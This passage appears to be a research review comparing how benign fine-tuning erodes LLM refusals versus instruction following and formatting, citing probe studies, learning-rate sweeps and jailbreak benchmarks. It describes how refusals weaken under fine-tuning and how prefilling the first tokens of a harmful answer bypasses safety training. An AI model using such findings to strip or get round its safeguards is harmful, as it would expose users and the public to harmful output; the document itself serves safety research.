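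Similarity between prompts could also explain the difference. A harmful request looks more like an Alpaca instruction than like a maths problem, so a change learned on Alpaca may carry over to it more easily. The rewritten datasets give this some support, though WinoGrande fits it less well. GSM8K did little harm even when rewritten as commands, while PIQA, which asks how to do practical things, did the most.

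If similarity explains why maths training has little effect on refusals, the training should also have little effect on other habits that ordinary chat prompts bring out, such as headings and polite openings. The small effect on refusals would then not be evidence of anything specific to safety. Neither study measured those other habits.

Training on tasks with definite answers does not always protect safety either. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied full fine-tuning to Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrow tasks. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after database queries, and to only 3.3% after GSM8K.

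### Probes at two positions

A lower refusal rate could mean that a model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does and helps anyway. Cao and colleagues used linear probes to tell these cases apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is a hidden state, the list of several thousand numbers that a layer of the network uses to represent a token.

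1. They gave the original chat model 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and recorded the hidden state h at a chosen token in each layer.
2. For each layer they fitted weights w and a constant b, so that the score w·h + b was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
3. They froze w and b.
4. They gave each fine-tuned model 288 new requests of each kind and scored its hidden states with the same w and b.

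They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were as

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation,

and divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original. The result works like the retained share of a behaviour, with a floor of zero, except that it describes information inside the network. Freezing the probe matters. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model could succeed by using different features, and would then not show whether the original ones had survived.

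Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a template whose closing tokens mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers took hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that these positions carry different information. Hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also altered the hidden states of harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the states in the "harmful" direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them in the "refusal" direction mostly left it at "No",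 although the same push makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

At the end of the request, the harmfulness probe kept 0.97 to 1.13 times its original separation in all 138 fine-tuned models, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the median retained separation was 0.87 in runs where refusal held and 0.38 in runs where it weakened. Less separation remained in runs where compliance with harmful requests had risen more (rank correlation of −0.87).

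Refusal fell because harmful requests moved towards the harmless side. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 in the original Llama and the average harmful request scores 1, a request for instructions on robbing a bank went from 1.02 to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the model began planning the heist. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the request scored 1.01 and the model refused.

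Calling the readout at the end of the request "intact" slightly overstates the result. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from collections not used to fit the probes, models with weakened refusal retained 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. The gap between the two positions is smaller but remains.

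Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have not forgotten the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This is well supported, but forgetting could still be the cause of the lost refusals. As they note, a probe can already detect harmfulness in base models, before any post-training. The models therefore kept a distinction they had learned before post-training, while the link from harmfulness to refusal, which post-training added or strengthened, weakened. Links that post-training built for other behaviours could weaken in the same way.

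### A probe for request length

Every fine-tuning run trains the model to produce new first tokens, so some change at the end of the template is unavoidable. To see how much of the change was general, Cao and colleagues fitted and froze another set of probes for a property unrelated to harm, namely whether a request was longer than the median for its class. These are the median retained separations:

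| Information | End of request, refusal held | End of request, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal held | End of template, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

In runs where refusal held, the model lost more of the length information than of the harmfulness information, so harmfulness information is not simply easier to disrupt. The model lost more of the harmfulness information only when refusal weakened. The two kinds of run differed by 0.49 in the harmfulness information they retained, but by only 0.14 in length information. Within each of the eight models, every run that weakened refusal retained less harmfulness information than every run that preserved refusal. The same was true of length information in only two models.

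General disturbance at this position therefore accounts for some of the loss, but probably not for most of the difference between runs. In that sense the change is specific to refusal. This doesn't show that refusal is more fragile than other trained behaviours, because the researchers sorted the runs by how much refusal had weakened. A model starts to refuse at the end of the template, so information closely tied to refusal should differ there between the two sets of runs. Length isn't tied to a comparable behaviour that the model could lose. The length probes were also less accurate at the start, so the proportions are harder to compare.

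A fairer control would be something that post-training taught the model to act on, such as whether the user asked for a bulleted list. If that information also fell to around 0.4 in runs where models stopped writing lists, there would be no sign that safety is especially fragile.

After OLMo-2-13B was trained on GSM8K, its length-probe score fell to 0.75 even at the end of the request, where the median across all runs was 0.99. GSM8K may therefore have changed this model more broadly than the other runs did, and the lost refusals may be one result.

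### The course of the loss

For one seed of each LoRA run, Cao and colleagues also tested checkpoints during training. These are the medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal:

| Step | Examples seen | Rise in harmful compliance | Harmfulness separation retained at end of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 25 | 200 | 9 points | 0.50 |
| 50 | 400 | 18 points | 0.46 |
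| 100 | 800 | 20 points | 0.46 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 22 points | 0.45 |

Of the final 22-point rise, 9 points appeared by step 25 and another 9 by step 50. The rise then nearly stopped. The shrinking learning rate is unlikely to be the main reason, since on the schedule the researchers describe it was still about half its peak at step 100. Most of the internal change was complete by step 25, sooner than the change in behaviour.

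The loss may be even faster under full fine-tuning. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in 10 steps and to 14.9% by the end of the run, after more than 600 steps. With dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end. In both cases, over 85% of the increase came in the first 10 steps.

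The size of those first updates seems to be the cause. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps instead of starting at its full value, the final share of harmful answers fell from 23.4% to 3.8% for summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for database queries. The model learned each task equally well under both schedules. The product of learning rate and steps hardly differs between the schedules, so it can't explain the result. But a gradual start doesn't always preserve refusals. Many of the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues lost them despite a gradual start over about six steps.

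None of these experiments tracked another skill step by step, so formatting or instruction following may have declined as fast as refusals did. If the early steps changed the model most, any behaviour would tend to change most during those steps.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with other skills before and after training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B further to refuse harmful requests, which brought compliance with those requests to 0%. They then fully fine-tuned the models on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs (25 steps). Compliance rose to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model and the amount of refusal training. For comparison, they trained separate copies on either SciQ, a set of science questions, or MUSE-News, a set of news articles, and put those copies through the same Alpaca training.

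| Skill | Model | Original score | After training on the skill | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ | Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News | Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News | Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are much more fragile than these skills. The drops in the table are far smaller for the skills, but the models had mostly learned them before the extra training. The original chat models scored almost as well, and Llama scored worse on SciQ after the extra training. Only Qwen's news score clearly improved, by 7.3 points, and the model kept 5.8 of them, or 79%. Its refusals, also trained in late, fell well below their original level. That one comparison favours the view that safety erodes faster, but it compares a behaviour with stored facts, which may last longer than behaviours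 of any kind.

### Dependence on the first few tokens

Refusals may be easy to lose because they depend so much on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. When they compared the chat model with its base model on the same harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

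Starting with a refusal was almost enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

They suggest that benign fine-tuning does its damage at these same positions. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while answers in the new data often go straight to the point. The training loss on the first tokens is therefore large, and so are the updates, which may disturb the openings of refusals as well. This fits how early in training refusals decline. It doesn't obviously explain why fine-tuning on GSM8K usually does so little damage, since its answers also go straight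 to the point.

To test whether shifts in the first tokens cause the loss of safety, the researchers penalised changes in the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each answer. Combined with the gradual start, this held the share of harmful answers to 3.2% for both summaries and database queries, but the gradual start alone held it to 3.8% and 3.3% respectively. Without the gradual start, the penalty held it to 2.0% for database queries but had almost no effect for summaries (23.1%). The penalty helped much more when the training data was deliberately harmful. For benign data, the evidence that these shifts cause the loss is mixed.

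It is also unclear where in the network the change takes place. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's hidden state at the start of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. They conclude that the final layer is mainly responsible. But that hidden state directly determines the probabilities of the next token, so copying it would restore the preference no matter which layers had changed. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, models that kept refusal and models that lost it already differed in layers 30% to 69% of the way through the network.

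The training method affects how much refusals depend on the opening of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged and standard preference training. Staged training lowered the probability of unsafe answers throughout the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average reduction was 2.7 times as large as the standard method's.

Other late-trained habits can depend on the first token as much as refusals do. Cao and colleagues ran the same LoRA training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This habit begins with the first token and has nothing to do with safety. Before the training, the model completed a block of reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After training on the instruction-style datasets, it did so in at most 50 of 676 test answers per run, and in at most 17 in eight of the nine runs. Llama-3.1-8B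 still declined or deflected at least 41% of harmful requests after LoRA training on the same data. This is a clear case of a late-trained behaviour eroding more than refusals did, although the comparison is unequal because every training example showed the model answering without such reasoning and none showed it helping with a crime.

Instructions that apply to a whole answer, such as a ban on commas, depend much less on the opening, but they are not necessarily more robust. If an answer has 15 places where a comma would be natural, and the model avoids it each time with a probability of 0.995, it obeys the ban in 93% of answers. If fine-tuning lowers the probability to 0.95, it obeys in only 46%. Small changes repeated throughout the answer can therefore break a ban on commas, while a refusal can fail because of one large change at the first token. Which fails first depends on how fine-tuning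 spreads its changes across the response.

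## Refusal and instruction following across learning rates

Joshi and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether refusals erode faster than another late-trained behaviour, because they measured refusals and instruction following on the same fine-tuned models. Their main aim was to show that SFT causes much less forgetting than is commonly thought if researchers choose the learning rate and batch size well. Two of the nine abilities they tracked concerned safety.

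They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three tasks. The science task has 2,674 four-option chemistry questions. The tool-use task has 4,046 examples in which the model must choose a software tool and fill in its inputs. The bar-exam task has 1,501 multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam for lawyers, with written explanations. For each task, they trained for two epochs at seven peak learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64), using three random seeds per setting.

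This data allows a fairer comparison than Alpaca does because both behaviours are nearly absent from it. The tasks give the model no practice at refusing, and none at the constraints in IFEval apart from a fixed layout for the answer.

The table shows the scores after plain SFT, at the setting Joshi and colleagues selected for each task. All three settings use a batch size of 16.

| Test | Before | Science (3 × 10⁻⁵) | Tool use (2 × 10⁻⁵) | Bar exam (5 × 10⁻⁵) |
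|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.3 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| Code | 60.1 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.9 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 39.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
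| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 71.2 |

Training raised the model's accuracy from 33.9% to 68.6% on science, from 41.2% to 69.8% on tool use and from 49.7% to 73.0% on the bar exam. General knowledge hardly changed, but bar-exam training damaged instruction following, safety, coding and maths together.

### Three ways to compare the losses

After bar-exam training, instruction following (IFEval) fell by 22.9 percentage points, more than WildGuardTest (12.0) or WildJailbreak (10.9). But WildJailbreak started at only 21.5, so it lost half its score, while IFEval lost 31% and WildGuardTest 16%. To compare these losses further, we need the floor for each benchmark.

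For both safety tests, Joshi and colleagues had an automatic judge label each answer and then scored the labels against the dataset's own, so a model also earns credit for answering harmless prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test set wrap HarmBench requests in jailbreak tactics, while the harmless ones imitate that form without the harmful intent. The bar-exam model scored 10.7%, just above the test's floor of 9.5%.

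WildGuardTest has a much higher floor. Rao and colleagues report that 945 of its 1,725 prompts are harmless and 754 are harmful, which leaves 26 without an agreed label. A model that never refused would score about 55%, so a score of 65.2 is only 10 points above the floor.

IFEval's floor, the score of a model that ignores every constraint, is harder to estimate, and Joshi and colleagues did not measure it. It is probably no higher than about 40, because one of their harsher tool-use runs scored 40.05. It could still be higher, because a model stuck in the format of a tool call might score lower than one that wrote ordinary answers. Many constraints are easy to satisfy by accident, so 20 seems a reasonable low guess. Both figures are rough estimates.

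| After bar-exam training | IFEval | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 22.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Percentage lost | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| Floor | 20–40 | about 55 | 9.5 |
| Retained share | 0.31–0.57 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Instruction following (IFEval) is the most fragile by points lost, but refusal of jailbreak prompts is by far the most fragile by retained share. The retained shares of IFEval and WildGuardTest are too close to rank, because their order depends on IFEval's floor. IFEval's share is lower than WildGuardTest's if that floor is above about 31, and higher if it is below.

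If the model answered every harmless prompt both before and after training, its safety scores correspond to refusing 49% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest before training and 23% after. On WildJailbreak, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 13% to about 1%.

That assumption favours the fine-tuned model. Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts that look dangerous, and chat models refuse some of these by mistake. If the original model wrongly refused 7% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardTest and the fine-tuned model refused none, the original must have refused 58% of the harmful ones to reach its score of 77.2. The retained share of refusals would then be 0.39 instead of 0.46. A model that becomes less cautious scores higher on the harmless prompts, which hides part of the loss on the harmful ones.

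### The other tasks and a larger model

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has twice as many parameters. These are the retained shares for plain SFT in all six cases, with IFEval's floor again between 20 and 40:

| Model | Task | IFEval | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Science | 0.73–0.83 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 7B | Tool use | 0.78–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
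| 7B | Bar exam | 0.31–0.57 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 14B | Science | 0.86–0.91 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 14B | Tool use | 0.88–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 14B | Bar exam | 0.93–0.96 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

WildJailbreak has the lowest retained share every time. After science or tool-use training, the smaller model's gap between WildJailbreak and IFEval is within the noise. That model's WildJailbreak score started only 12 points above the floor, so a sampling error of about 1 point shifts the retained share by roughly 0.08. The larger model's gaps are too wide for sampling error to explain.

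The results on WildGuardTest are different. Instruction following clearly eroded more than refusals in the smaller model after science training, and the opposite clearly happened in the larger model after bar-exam training. The remaining four cases are close.

The 14B bar-exam run is the best evidence that safety can erode first, because the result holds whichever measure is used. IFEval fell by 2.2 points, which is no more than the sampling error of a test with about 420 instructions, while WildGuardTest fell by 6.4 and WildJailbreak by 17.7. The MATH score also fell, from 76.2 to 56.6, which is a retained share of 0.74 if the floor is zero, the same as for WildGuardTest. Some of that drop may be due to formatting, because the grader looks for a final answer in a box and the bar-exam task teaches the model to put its answer between tags.

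Jailbreak refusals might fall the most only because they started out weak. Dividing the odds of a behaviour by 7 takes it from 95% to 73%, which is 77% of its starting level, or from 55% to 15%, which is only 27%. Comparing the odds directly allows for this. In the smaller model, bar-exam training divided the odds of refusing a harmful WildJailbreak prompt by about 12, the odds of refusing a harmful WildGuardTest prompt by about 3, and the odds of obeying an IFEval instruction by between 3 and 6, depending on the floor. In the larger model, it divided them by about 5, 1.8 and 1.1 respectively. The factor of 12 is very uncertain because it rests on around 20 remaining refusals, but a weak start does not seem to explain the whole difference.

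In the smaller model, the gap between the two safety tests is wider than the gap between WildGuardTest and IFEval. "Safety" is therefore too broad a category for this comparison, at least when it includes jailbreaks. More than half of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest are direct requests, and the model still refused a fair number of those after it had almost stopped refusing disguised ones.

### Selected settings and the full sweep

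All these figures come from settings that Joshi and colleagues picked for their balance of learning and retention. For each of the 21 combinations, they computed

U = (gain on the new task) + (change in the average of the nine retained abilities)

on a validation set, and took the combination with the highest value. On science, a researcher who looked only at the new task would have chosen a setting that scored 2.2 points better and forgot 7.1 points more. The table of SFT results therefore understates what careless fine-tuning on science would do. It doesn't understate the bar-exam result, because there both rules choose the same setting. Bar-exam training seems to have a real cost. When Joshi and colleagues allowed an average loss of at most 2 points, the gain on the exam shrank from 23.3 points to 7.3.

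A search for the learning rate at which each behaviour fails needs separate scores at several rates. For the smaller model and tool use, IFEval has three such scores:

| Peak learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Rate × steps | Tool use | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 506 | 0.0051 | 66.3 | 69.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 506 | 0.0101 | 69.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 126 | 0.0063 | 67.4 | 40.1 |

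The run at the highest rate learned about as much as the others but lost 33 points of instruction following. If learning rate times steps measures how far a run moves the weights, this run moved them less than the middle run did, yet it lost more than four times as many points. Instruction following is therefore sensitive to the size of individual updates, as refusals were in the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-Chat, so this sensitivity is probably not specific to refusals.

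The lowest and highest of these rates have no matching safety scores. Joshi and colleagues plot the rest of the sweep as averages over groups of tests, and they never give both an IFEval score and a refusal score for the same model and task at two SFT learning rates. We therefore can't tell from the sweep whether refusals collapse at some rate while instruction following holds, or the reverse. Comparing the bar-exam run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with the science run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ doesn't help, because the task changed along with the rate.

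To show how the losses were related, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the score changes for each pair of abilities, across all the settings they tried on the science task. A correlation of 1 means the two changes lie on a straight line. Most pairs were strongly correlated, and the pattern was much the same for the other two tasks and the larger model.

Joshi and colleagues tried choosing settings using only three of the nine abilities. On all three tasks, MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest led to the same choices as the full set, although none of them tests instruction following. This suggests that a developer who tunes for those three would also protect instruction following.

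Two behaviours can be strongly correlated across learning rates and still fail at different rates. In a hypothetical set of four runs at increasing learning rates, refusals might lose 0, 10, 25 and 40 points while instruction following loses 0, 0, 10 and 40. Refusals fail first, but the correlation is still 0.92 because both scores are high at the lowest learning rate and low at the highest. Correlated losses are good evidence of a shared cause, such as large updates, but reveal little about which behaviour fails first.

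The results differ more clearly by type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores on the five tests that require free-form answers (IFEval, code, MATH and the two safety tests) fell by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method. Scores on the four tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. Differences in the score a model can get by guessing explain a small part of this gap. WinoGrande has two options, so guessing gets 50% and the original score of 71 could fall by only 21 points, but the MMLU score could fall by 47.

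Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to produce valid answers more than the knowledge behind them, and that multiple-choice versions of the free-form tests could check this. For refusals, such a test might ask the model whether it should help with a request. Using probes, Cao and colleagues found harmfulness information intact in models that had stopped refusing, which supports Joshi and colleagues' suggestion.

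The upper end of that range is also suspect, because a model that drops 49 points is probably producing broken text. The five free-form scores averaged 60.9 before fine-tuning. A model that lost all its refusals, coding and maths and scored zero on IFEval would still average about 13, because it would get credit for answering the harmless prompts in the safety tests. That is a drop of 48 points, so a model that drops 49 must also be failing on harmless prompts. Such runs are weak evidence about which behaviour is more fragile, and including them makes a correlation look stronger than it would among models that still work.

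Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the weights had moved or in the loss on the new task between runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't, so neither measure identified the bad runs in advance. They also observed that catastrophic forgetting begins early in training, so stopping after fewer epochs would not prevent it.

Neither they nor the other studies discussed so far tested refusals and IFEval at successive checkpoints of one run. Guo and colleagues measured refusals alongside MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, but those three benchmarks test knowledge and reading comprehension, not behaviour trained late.

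### On-policy data or gentler settings?

Joshi and colleagues were responding to an argument that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers written by someone else. On-policy methods, such as reinforcement learning, train a model on answers it has just written itself.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used correct answers from a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. After each run, they measured the average change on the tasks the model had not trained on, including WildJailbreak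 and WildGuardTest.

SFT reduced performance on the other tasks far more than GRPO did. Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on MMLU with SFT but lost 38.5 on the other tasks, while with GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 9 points on MMLU with either method, but lost 14.6 on the other tasks with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO.

Chen and colleagues explain this through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Write π*(y) for the probability that an ideal model gives to answer y, and π(y) for the probability from the model in training. SFT minimises the forward divergence,

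KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ_y π*(y) log(π*(y) / π(y)).

Each term is weighted by π*(y), so the model incurs a large penalty for any ideal answer to which it assigns low probability. It has to spread its probability over all the ideal answers, and some of that probability comes from its earlier behaviours. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), where the weights are the model's own probabilities. The model can then meet the objective by shifting answers it already gives towards the new task and leaving the rest unchanged.

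They illustrate the idea with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The simulated model also consists of two curves. By the time the model covered 90% of the new task, training with forward KL had reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 12 percentage points, while reverse KL had reduced it by almost nothing. The result depends on the set-up. When the model had only one curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70), and when the new task was very far from anything the model already did, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. The simulation is more a helpful illustration of the argument than evidence for it.

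The experiments on real models are more persuasive. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning method, which doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, learned less but, on MMLU and Countdown, forgot no more. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch.

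Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B still lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on its own correct MMLU answers, which it had written once, before fine-tuning. This is surprising because Fraser and colleagues found that the same model kept most of its refusals after training on its own answers to Dolly and Alpaca. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for this model, which may be high enough to do damage even when the model trains on text it wrote itself.

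Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons and changed only the learning rate and batch size. These are their results for training on MMLU:

| Model | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on MMLU | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
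| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +8.7 | −0.1 |

Gentler settings eliminated forgetting in the 8-billion-parameter model and helped it learn more, so off-policy data alone can't be enough to cause catastrophic forgetting. In the smaller model, these settings eliminated most of the forgetting, but GRPO still learned and retained more.

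Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves, and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same performance on the new task, even after ten epochs. Batch size probably explains the disagreement. With 12,000 training examples and a batch size of 128, two epochs make only 188 steps and ten make 938. A batch size of 16 gives 1,500 steps in two epochs, enough for the model to learn the task at a low learning rate. The original settings are also in some doubt. The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Joshi and colleagues found 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the released training script, and the higher rate came close to reproducing the published loss.

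Neither side of this dispute settles whether models lose refusals before instruction following. Chen and colleagues report only averages over the other tasks, even in their appendix, so a loss of 38.5 points could be split in almost any way between safety and the rest. When they trained on instruction following, comparing its loss with that of refusals would have been unfair anyway, because the data rehearsed instruction following. They do report one late-trained behaviour separately. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before fine-tuning, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and none after SFT on Countdown, so a behaviour unrelated to safety can evidently disappear completely.

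Joshi and colleagues do give separate scores for self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that needs only example answers. The model in training writes its own answer to a prompt. A second copy, which also sees the example answer, supplies a probability for every possible next token along the way, and training pulls the first copy towards those probabilities. At its selected settings on Qwen2.5-7B, this method did not reliably protect the behaviours that matter here:

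| Test | Before | Science, SFT | Science, self-distillation | Bar exam, SFT | Bar exam, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.3 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| MATH | 72.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 70.0 |

After science training, all three late-trained scores were lower with self-distillation than with SFT. After bar-exam training, self-distillation prevented nearly all of the loss in maths and a good part of the loss on WildGuardTest, but none of the loss in instruction following. The retained share there was 0.72 for WildGuardTest, at most 0.56 for IFEval and 0.19 for WildJailbreak. Instruction following therefore eroded more than WildGuardTest refusals by every measure, though jailbreak refusals again kept the smallest share. In the larger model, after SFT on the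 same questions, WildGuardTest lost more than IFEval. Which of those two erodes more therefore appears to depend on the model and the training method as well as on the behaviours.

### How far a low learning rate protects

The idea that a low learning rate protects earlier abilities predates this dispute. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on medical calculations and on matching shoppers' searches to products. They compared learning rates as low as 10⁻⁶ with the 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ common in earlier studies. The lower rates preserved much more of the models' average score on IFEval, coding and school maths, and the models usually learned the new task about as well. Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting that falls as each update gets smaller.

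They found that when the shopping examples contained only the correct label, without written reasoning, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as little harm as 10⁻⁶. They attribute this to hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. A short label contains few of these, while a written explanation in an unfamiliar style contains many, and each produces a large update. This bears on the difference between instruction-style and task-style data. It could also explain why bar-exam training, with its written explanations, did so much more damage than science or tool use, although it also ran at the highest rate of the three. Their average includes no safety test, so it can't show whether low rates protect refusals to the same degree.

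*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still reports a large loss from SFT, with general abilities falling by an average of 33.2 points. In one example, SFT raised a model's accuracy in maths from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped obeying the format constraints in the prompt. Given the reruns by Joshi and colleagues, the learning rate and batch size are the first things to check when a reported loss is this large.

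A lower learning rate can also harm instruction following more than a higher one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training, was trained to reason through problems. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 after one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 40.5 after one epoch at 10⁻⁵, and a second epoch at the lower rate raised it only to 41.6. One possible reason is that the score drops early in this kind of training and recovers later, and the run at the lower rate had not yet recovered. The result may not carry over to benign fine-tuning of a finished chat model, because this was a base model learning a new way of answering.

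The starting score in that experiment complicates the broader comparison between refusals and instruction following. A base model that scores 64.2 on IFEval learned much of what the test measures before any post-training. If the same is true of Qwen2.5, its IFEval score may have held up in the 14B bar-exam run because it learned to follow instructions early, rather than because of anything special about safety.

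## Refusal, formatting and conversation after legal and medical fine-tuning

IFEval covers only one of the habits that post-training gives a chat model. Thede and colleagues tracked many more, including answer length, formatting, correct use of software tools and whether the model keeps to what it agreed earlier in a conversation. Most of the team work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, and they chose the kind of data that a company would use to adapt a chat model for its own customers.

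The experiments used seven chat models from three families: Qwen (80, 14 and 4 billion parameters), Llama (70 and 8 billion) and Gemma (12 and 4 billion). Each model was fine-tuned separately on legal and on medical data. The supervised fine-tuning data for each field had 60,000 examples, half from the field and half general instructions, coding problems and chat. Every model went through the data once, at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate in the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-Chat.

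### Three groups of behaviour

The CapTrack test suite has about 14,500 items in three groups, called CAN, WILL and HOW. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, sticking to the evidence and working in several languages. WILL covers what it does by default: whether it answers at all, how much information it gives, how long it writes and how often it uses bullet points, tables and emojis. HOW covers carrying out instructions, including obeying constraints, producing a required layout, calling tools, keeping track of a conversation and citing sources.

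Refusals and formatting both belong to WILL, and instruction following belongs to HOW. The distinction is useful because a model may stop drawing tables unprompted but still be able to draw one when asked.

For each test, the researchers calculate

change = 100 × (s_t − s_0) / s_0,

where s_0 is the original model's score and s_t is the score after training. They call a loss of 10% to 20% major and anything beyond 20% catastrophic. They reverse scores for which a high number is bad, such as the rate of made-up claims, so that a negative change always counts as forgetting. This works less well for style, because there is no correct number of bullet points. Shorter and plainer answers count as forgetting here, although Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some users would prefer them.

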